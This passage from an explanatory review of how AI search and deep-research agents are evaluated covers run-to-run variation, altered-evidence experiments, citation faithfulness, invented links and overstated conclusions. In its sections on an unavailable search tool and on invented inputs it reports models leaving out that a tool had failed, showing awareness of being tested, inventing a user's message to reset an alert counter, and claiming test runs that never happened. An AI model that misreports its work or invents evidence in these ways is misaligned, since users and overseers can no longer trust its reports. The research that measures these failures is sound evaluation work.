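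Agreement was highest for countries and known hacker groups, which come from fairly short lists, and close to zero for security products and techniques. For most kinds of name, new ones kept appearing at a steady rate up to the tenth report, so ten reports did not come close to covering everything the system might mention.

Two accurate reports on a broad topic can still show low agreement, because they can select different facts or cite different web addresses for the same claim. Pykälä and Kaski did not check whether the statements were true, so the low agreement they found does not establish a high error rate. They studied one system and one question, and used language models to extract and match the names, which may have introduced some errors. Their design cannot separate differences in what the agent found from differences in what it included in its report. Still, a reader who runs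 a request once and treats the result as a survey of the field will miss most of what another run would have included.

Disagreement is more serious when the question has one complete answer, because two different lists can't both be right. In the DeepSearchQA tests, running Google's agent eight times per question instead of once raised the share of fully correct answers from 67.2% to 85.7%, so the agent did not get the same questions right every time. If the higher figure counts a question as solved whenever any of the eight lists is right, it overstates the benefit to users, who have no answer key to identify the right list.

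This variation affects how to interpret small differences in scores. DRACO's margins are only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but they reflect repeated grading and leave out the variation from one report to the next. To find out whether a new version of a deep research agent is better, a tester should run each version several times on every question and compare the difference between versions with the differences between runs of the same version.

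## Experiments that change or remove the evidence

An AI search system that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a supporting page may still have answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues, who use this example, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page helped cause the statement. Ordinary citation checks test whether the page supports the statement, but to test whether it helped cause the statement, an experimenter has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

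### One altered date

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the House Administration Committee in the US Congress. The model answered 1975 from memory, but the correct year is 1976. When given a document with the correct year, it answered 1976, so it had probably used the document. If it had already answered 1976 from memory, the second answer would not have shown whether it used the document.

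The researchers then altered the year in the document. If the document gives 1987, these are the possible replies:

| Reply | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| 1987 | The model followed the document |
| 1975 | The model kept the answer it gave from memory |
| 1976 | The answer is right, but it matches neither the altered year nor the earlier reply. Other details in the document may have helped |
| Some other year | The model may have misread the document, mixed it with memory or guessed |
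| The document gives 1987, but this looks wrong | The model noticed a conflict and told the user |
| I don't know | The model abstained, perhaps because of the conflict |

GPT-4o answered 1977, which matched neither source. When the document gave 1965, it answered 1965. When the document gave 1899 or 2053, it went back to 1975. This doesn't show that the model ignored the document, since it may have processed the year 2053 and ruled it out as impossible. Answers also vary between runs, so a tester should run both the original and altered versions more than once before attributing a change to the document.

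### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Wu and colleagues did this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or comical ones. They then looked at the cases where either the model's memory or the document was right, but not both. These are the results for three of the six models:

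| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: followed the false document | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept the false memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 (small version) | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

The remaining replies matched neither source. All three models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was right. They differed much more in how often they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

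The models repeated plausible errors more often than absurd ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. When given a document that listed the dose as 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the document listed 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models were also more likely to follow a document when they had been less confident in their own answer. When the researchers added four more documents per question, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus followed the false one less often but were less accurate overall.

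GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and at least one printed example is faulty. It gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

Developers have long since replaced these 2024 models, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) trains models to use reliable documents, resist misleading ones and fall back on memory when the evidence is poor. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without documents, as Wu and colleagues did, but uses the comparison to detect conflicts before the system answers. According to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), existing methods still tend to favour either the documents or the model's memory. These papers propose remedies but do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 make either mistake, and the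 rates for GPT-4o may not hold for them.

### Why one score is not enough

A system can fail by following a false source or by ignoring a true one. If it always copies the document, it never ignores a true source, but it follows every false one. Always answering from memory has the opposite effect, so a system that never reads anything would get full marks on a test made up only of false documents.

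Wu and colleagues therefore average the two kinds of case. Claude 3 Opus scores 74.3% on this measure and GPT-4o 61.5%. Llama 3 scores 50.1%, about the same as a system that always copies the document. But an equal average assumes that the document is right in half of all conflicts. The next table applies the rates above to other proportions:

| Share of conflicts in which the document is right | Always copies the document | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
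|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61.5% | 74.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

If the document is right in more than about 86% of conflicts, a system that always copies it would be more accurate than Claude 3 Opus. The best behaviour therefore depends on how accurate the search results are. A developer whose system searches only a hospital's approved guidelines might want it to follow them nearly always, while a system that searches the open web needs to be better at rejecting false pages.

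Tests also differ in which behaviour they mark as correct. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes about 1,000 school science questions with passages that support a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. Ming and colleagues told models to answer using only the passage, and marked the false answer as correct. According to Bang and colleagues' summary of the results, models often answered from common knowledge instead. ClashEval would mark those answers as correct.

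Whether a model should repeat the source's figure depends on the request. Someone who asks what a contract says wants its terms, even if they are unusual, while someone who asks for a safe dose wants the right dose, even if the source gives a different one. For an ordinary question, the most useful reply may give the source's figure and point out that it conflicts with other information. A score that only records which figure the model chose would not show whether the model mentioned the conflict.

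### Documents without the answer

A tester can remove a fact instead of changing it. Ming and colleagues edited passages for about 2,400 questions to remove the answers, and instructed the model to answer "unknown" if the passage did not have the information. One passage gave the shares of Dallas commuters who used carpools and public transport in 2015, but the question was about 2009.

All 18 models scored lower on the edited passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%, even though the best score on the originals was only 80.1%. A model that answers accurately when the passage contains the answer may therefore still fail to detect when the answer is missing.

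Real search results often lack part of the answer even when no one has edited them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a false page can be sufficient.

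The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether the documents supplied with a question contained enough information to answer it, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. It classified the documents as insufficient for 55.4% of the examples from Musique, a set of questions that require several facts. A wrong answer on such a test may therefore result from the search missing necessary information rather than the model misreading the documents.

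Adding documents made all three leading models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was an improvement, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents weren't sufficient to answer the question. The drop that Xie and colleagues found on unanswerable questions was smaller for most models.

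The leading models also gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient documents. Many of these answers probably came from training. Others combined a fact from the documents with one from training. For example, one question was about the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess had a 50% chance of being correct.

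Such answers are true but only partly grounded in the documents, or not at all. A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would lose all of these answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

### Search results that conflict or mislead

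For another part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues paired an original passage with an altered one that supported a different answer, such as another name for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. They told the model to reply "conflict" if the passages disagreed. Results on these questions, about 1,500 in all, varied widely between families of models. But people using AI search seldom include such a warning that sources may conflict.

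*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used real search results instead of altered ones. Researchers spent eight months writing 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The hardest 111 form a set called SEAL-0. Several models failed each of these questions in 10 to 15 attempts per model, so early scores were near zero by design.

These are results on the full set of 254:

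| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |

Search halved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell by 17.7 points on questions whose answers never change and rose by 1.6 points on fast-changing questions. This suggests that the search results often led to wrong answers where the model would have answered correctly from memory. But the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's instructions, whereas the OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's own search. GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with ChatGPT's search and 14.6% with pasted results, so part of DeepSeek-R1's loss may come from the use of pasted results.

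Even when the researchers supplied only documents that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%, so misleading pages were not the only difficulty. The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers who had not helped to write them tried a sample of 50. They averaged 38.8% with Google and 50.4% when given five pages, one of which had the answer. OpenAI's o3 got 28.0% of the sample right.

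On the 111 questions in SEAL-0, GPT-5 scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, and warn that the questions may have been in its training data or search results. With so few questions, the 43.2% also has a margin of error of about nine points. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning does not reliably help, partly because o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Those scores are 13, 19 and 16 correct answers, which are too close to show a gain or a loss.

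### Citations added after the fact

The experiments so far test whether documents affect the answer, but even when they do, a citation can still point to the wrong document. Some systems write the answer first and then look for supporting pages, so their citations may be accurate but cannot show where the statements came from.

Wallat and colleagues tested a system that writes its citations together with the answer, which should make faithful citations more likely. They used Command R+, a 2024 Cohere model trained to answer from documents, and questions that people had typed into Google. If the model answered "the emperor penguin" and cited one document, for example, the researchers added only the words "emperor penguin" to the end of a different document and ran the question again. If the model then cited that document for the same statement, they took this as a sign that it was matching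 words instead of citing its real source.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the researchers had picked the document at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the model repeated its earlier statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time.

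The 57% is therefore the rate at which one model failed a particular test designed to mislead it, not the share of its everyday citations that are unfaithful. A relevant document with the right words added may also look like real support, so the model may have misread it. Khan and Bhuyan's later experiment found a much lower rate, about one in seven.

The design also leaves the original document unchanged, so it does not directly test whether that document caused the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test: altering the relevant fact in the cited document. If the citation is faithful, the model should then change its statement or use other evidence. If the model repeats the same answer and citation, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful, because the altered document no longer supports the answer.

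### When the search tool is unavailable

Disabling the search tool removes all the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tested models this way on a task that would normally need a search, and measured how often the model's final message did not mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

That is a relative reduction of 90%, but the ratio does not show how common the problem is. Astra would avoid 450 failures per 1,000 tasks if the rates were 50% and 5%, but only nine if they were 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so the rates in ChatGPT may be lower.

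The test measures only whether the response mentions that the search tool was broken, so a false answer can pass and a correct answer from memory can fail. Mentioning the failure is still useful because readers then know that nothing in the answer comes from a current source.

Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised a test. In a separate experiment with simulated coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These figures do not show that such awareness affected the search test.

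### Invented inputs and invented test runs

A model can also report evidence that never existed. Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, the results of tools or a user's earlier messages. In AI search, this would include attributing a sentence to a page that does not contain it. In one case, Anthropic was using Claude Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. The model made up a user's name and a message from that user, "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored.

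Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model it compared. An investigator model played the user and could invent tools and their results, and Anthropic's own Mythos 5 scored the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly lower (better) for input hallucination than earlier Claude models. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is not an error rate, because it is an average on a scale with a maximum of ten and includes sessions in which the problem was unlikely to arise.

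Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

In one session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. In its notes, the model claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in test runs, but it had run no tests and had no tool for running code. Anthropic examined the session with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at a given word into an English description. The descriptions at the false claim included the phrases "never actually ran it" and "inventing a narrative".

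The transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The readout adds evidence that the model internally represented the runs as never having happened. If so, the claim was unlike the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues describe, which were guesses made for lack of knowledge, and better knowledge would not have prevented it. But the readout is the output of a trained system and may be wrong. It may also reflect only what any reader could infer from a session without code tools. A stronger test would compare it with readouts from sessions in which a model did run its code.

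The case makes it plausible that a model can report work as done while internally representing it as not done. But one session cannot show how often Fable 5.1 does this, or how often an AI search system claims to have read a page that it never opened. Anthropic also chose most of the transcripts for this analysis because its monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, and the released model had more training than the early snapshot.

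## Checking long answers and their citations claim by claim

An answer key works for questions with one short answer, but most AI search answers run to several paragraphs and contain many statements. To measure how often those statements are false or unsupported, testers split each answer into claims and check them one at a time. The error rate depends on how they split the text, what evidence they use and how they combine the verdicts.

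### From an answer to an error rate

Suppose a system writes, "The museum is well worth a visit. It opened in 1998, and adult tickets cost £12." The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims with one fact each, and rewrites them so that they make sense alone. "It opened in 1998" becomes "The museum opened in 1998".
2. The tester drops statements that no evidence could settle, such as the opinion that the museum is worth a visit.
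3. For each remaining claim, the tester looks for evidence in a supplied document, on the cited page or elsewhere on the web.
4. A person or a grader model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The tester combines the verdicts, usually into a claim-level or response-level error rate.

If tickets actually cost £15, one of the two remaining claims is false, so the error rate is 50%. Judging whole sentences would give 100%, because the only factual sentence contains an error. If the model also extracted the claim "The museum sells adult tickets", the claim-level error rate would be 33%.

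### Few safe claims or many useful ones

*FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), applied this procedure to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. The score is an average over all the biographies that the model did not refuse to write:

FActScore = average of (supported claims / all claims in the biography)

FActScore weights every biography equally, whatever its length. If one biography has 1 supported claim out of 2 and another has 18 out of 18, the score is 75%, although 19 of the 20 claims (95%) are supported.

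The formula also favours caution. A model that writes only ten claims, all correct, scores 100%. One that writes 60 and gets six wrong scores 90%, even though its reader learns 54 correct facts instead of ten. LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts from Google DeepMind that ask for long answers, comes with a score that rewards quantity as well. *S* is the number of supported claims, *U* is the number of unsupported ones, and *K* is the number of supported claims that the tester thinks a reader wants:

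precision = *S*/(*S* + *U*)

recall = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 27.0% |
| Long | 54 | 6 | 90% | 94.7% | 87.1% |

The short answer scores higher if ten facts are enough, and the long one scores much higher if the reader wants 64, one of the values in the LongFact paper. Recall here measures only the number of facts, so 64 trivial ones would get a perfect recall score.

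LongFact's automatic checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluHard* that SAFE runs five Google searches for each claim, using the earlier results to write the next query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. It reads only the search snippets, not the pages, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows. It can also accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous.

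These problems matter less for well-known facts, which are most of what LongFact tests. The GPT-5 models have an error rate of around 1% on LongFact even without search, so it no longer separates strong models well. Even so, OpenAI has used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore in its reports.

### Checking against a supplied document

Some tests give the model a document and check the answer against that document alone, which removes the need to search for evidence. FACTS Grounding, one of the four tests in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, supplies a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarise it. Grader models first reject any reply that does not properly address the request, so a model cannot pass by writing one vague, safe sentence. They then check each remaining reply against the document and score it as a whole, so a single unsupported claim fails it.

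The software company Vectara runs a similar test on summaries. The model being tested must summarise an article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information given and without drawing inferences. Vectara's detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate but reports them separately, so readers can see whether a model got a low rate by declining difficult articles.

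In late 2025 the company replaced its set of 1,000 articles with a set of more than 7,700, including longer and more technical ones. Rates rose sharply. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

If each summary had ten claims and the errors were independent, about 1.5% of claims would have to be unsupported for 13.6% of summaries to contain at least one. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true, since even a correct inference or a fact from training counts as unsupported under the test's rules. That might help explain why several strong reasoning models did worse than a small one, though Vectara did not test this. The company sells its detection model and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

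Neither test involves choosing sources, so a system with a perfect score on both could still repeat Germain's hot dog story.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In AI search, the evidence for a claim is usually the page linked beside it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that most later studies use in some form. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their statement.

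Here is an invented answer about a swimming pool:

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool opened in 1998. | A | A gives the year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It has six lanes and a diving board. | B, C | B mentions the lanes and C the board | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Adult entry costs £4. | A | A gives no price | No | 0 of 1 |
| The pool closes on Mondays. | None | – | No | – |

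Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help support their sentences, so precision is 75%. In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5% for four AI search engines.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's other citations support the rest. If the system had not cited page C, the second sentence would not have been fully supported, so the citation to page B would not have counted. Recall would have fallen to 25% and precision to 33%.

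A system can raise its recall by leaving things out. Without the sentence about Mondays, recall would be 67%, although the reader would know less. Neither measure tests whether a statement is true.

### Addresses that do not exist

A citation is useless if its web address is invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open the pages that ten systems, most of them from 2025, cited in answers to 100 research questions. When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified an address with an archived copy as stale, meaning a real page had disappeared, and one without a copy as hallucinated.

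Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated by this definition. The paper calls the hallucination rates conservative, but they could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as hallucinated.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate of invented addresses, 13.3%. It cited about 113 addresses per question, so each report had about 15 invented ones on average. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search, with a pooled rate of 10.7% compared with 4.8%. But they tested only two deep research agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses pooled for that group. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rates of most models with ordinary search.

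Four OpenAI models with ordinary search gave no stale addresses, so every address that failed had no trace in the archive. A system that copies addresses from real search results should sometimes pick up a page that has since disappeared. The lack of stale addresses therefore suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory, although the sample was only about 300 to 400 addresses per model.

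Dead links in citations are easy to detect automatically. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether a link loads, and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

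### Working links without the facts

A working link can still lead to a page that does not contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. A citation failed this last check, called "Fact Check", if the page contradicted the claim, did not mention it or left it uncertain.

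| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations fail when compared with the details, though someone who clicks on the links and glances at the pages would find almost nothing wrong. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 22 points below Opus 4.5.

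These failure rates are much higher than the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues found to be unsupported in Google's AI Overviews. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, while Onweller and colleagues judged each citation separately. In the pool example, pages B and C together support the second sentence, but each could fail alone because it lacks half the facts. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not belong to.

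Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's score fell by 79% and Opus 4.6's by 28%. Over 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every setting.

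Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which fits the evidence that longer texts make models less accurate. But a model that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims. If it makes 10 cited claims after two searches and 100 after 150 searches, the reader gets 58 supported claims instead of eight, even though the share of claims that are supported falls from 80% to 58%. A report written after two tool calls probably has few citations, so the starting figures may be imprecise. To separate the two explanations, a tester could keep the claims that a report must cover the same and vary only the number of pages the model reads.

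### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Even if every citation supports its sentence, a report's conclusions can misrepresent the sources as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They count a claim as smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For example, one report claimed that a method for training models on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data, but the cited papers showed only that the method reduces the problem.

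To measure smoothing, the researchers extract a report's main conclusions. One model searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches them for exceptions, limits and contrary results. A grader then compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

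They tested seven systems, several of them from the second half of 2026, on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
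| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages cover only a report's main conclusions, about seven per report, not individual facts. The boundary between fair simplification and smoothing is also a matter of judgement. A human annotator agreed on 62% of the conclusions that the grader scored 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower. Disagreement over the boundary is a less likely explanation for the large gap between Gemini and the GPT-5.6 models, especially for severe cases.

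This is partly because the systems seldom open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was usually an extract of a few hundred characters. An extract that short may miss a study's limitations, which often come late in the text.

The researchers tried giving the model the full text of the documents it had cited, instructing it to match its conclusions to the evidence, and doing both. With both, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either remedy alone had a much smaller effect.

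The revised reports were longer than the originals, so the models did not improve their scores by saying less. In one original report, Sonnet 5 or Luna had recommended "soft" protection for a model's earlier knowledge instead of permanently freezing it. The cited papers included successful examples of freezing, and the revised report listed both methods.

Singha Roy and colleagues also cite DeepTRACE, an earlier audit that found deep research agents gave one-sided answers to debate questions and made many statements that their listed sources did not support. Checking each sentence against its citation would catch the unsupported statements but could miss the one-sidedness.

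### Tracing errors through a multi-agent system

Many deep research products divide the work among several agents. Typically, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. An error in the report could have started at any of these stages.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare what each agent wrote with the material it had received. They distinguish four types of error. Suppose a web page states that a festival drew 40,000 visitors:

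| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The note gives 40,000 and the orchestrator writes 60,000 |
| Uncited input reliance | The note gives 40,000 without a source, and the orchestrator repeats it |
| Uncited output | The note cites the page, but the orchestrator leaves the citation out |
| Insufficient citations | The orchestrator adds ticket sales from a second page but cites only the first |

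Only the first of these makes the text unfaithful to the agent's material. In the other three, the agent reports its material correctly but gives the reader no adequate way to check it.

The researchers tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. For each unsupported sentence in a final report, they worked backwards from the orchestrator until they found an agent that had made an error.

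| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100.0% | 95% |

The three systems need different repairs. Most of AI-Q's errors were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page, which a programmer could fix without improving the model. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, often attached invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored close to MS-Agent's for quality on a standard benchmark, so those scores were a poor guide to whether the reports were faithful.

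AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in the final reports, although it made mistakes in only 30.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the final report. The tracing method also makes this result more likely, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first faulty agent. If both agents had mishandled a sentence, the error would be attributed only to the orchestrator.

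Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of summaries of several search results. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. In a separate test, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so chance could account for some of the gain in recall.

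### Difficult questions with and without search

HalluHard tests how much search reduces unsupported claims in long answers. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model writes the user's follow-up questions until the conversation has three replies. In the three non-programming fields, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions per field and checked up to five claims per reply.

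The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For example, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its designers had excluded answers that change over time. To catch such errors, the checker opens full pages and PDFs, and searches for up to five rounds if it needs more evidence.

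Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for packages, functions and settings that do not exist. A reply with even one such error counts as hallucinated.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
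| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, but that average combines claim-level rates in three fields with a response-level rate in programming. In those three fields alone, the average fell from 71.5% to 30.6%, a relative reduction of 57%. Nearly all the benefit was in research and medicine. In law, search lowered Opus 4.5's rate by about 12 points and raised GPT-5.2's slightly.

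The 60.0% for Opus 4.5 without search includes true statements with invented references, because the model had to recall its references as well as its facts. The figure therefore doesn't show that most of what the model wrote was false. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content that the source did not support remained common with search, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

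The choice of sources may explain some of the difference between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. A system can therefore get a lower rate by citing pages that are easy to read, even if a specialist would prefer the original papers.

In law, research and medicine, error rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. The models' input included their earlier replies, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references in a first reply reappeared in later ones. In programming, error rates tended to fall, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

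Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per reply allows a fair comparison of models whose replies differ in length. But a model that made only a few safe claims would still get a low error rate, because the test has no equivalent of LongFact's recall. The test dates from early 2026, and its error rates for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may be well above those of current models.

### Why published rates range from under 1% to over 30%

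The following rates all come from tests of leading models released between late 2025 and mid-2026. Aigazine reports the first two from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, which used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Test and model | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claim | The claim is incorrect | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's test, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answer | The answer has at least one major error | 5.8% |
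| Vectara's test, Gemini 3 Pro | Summary | The detector finds the summary inconsistent with the article | 13.6% |
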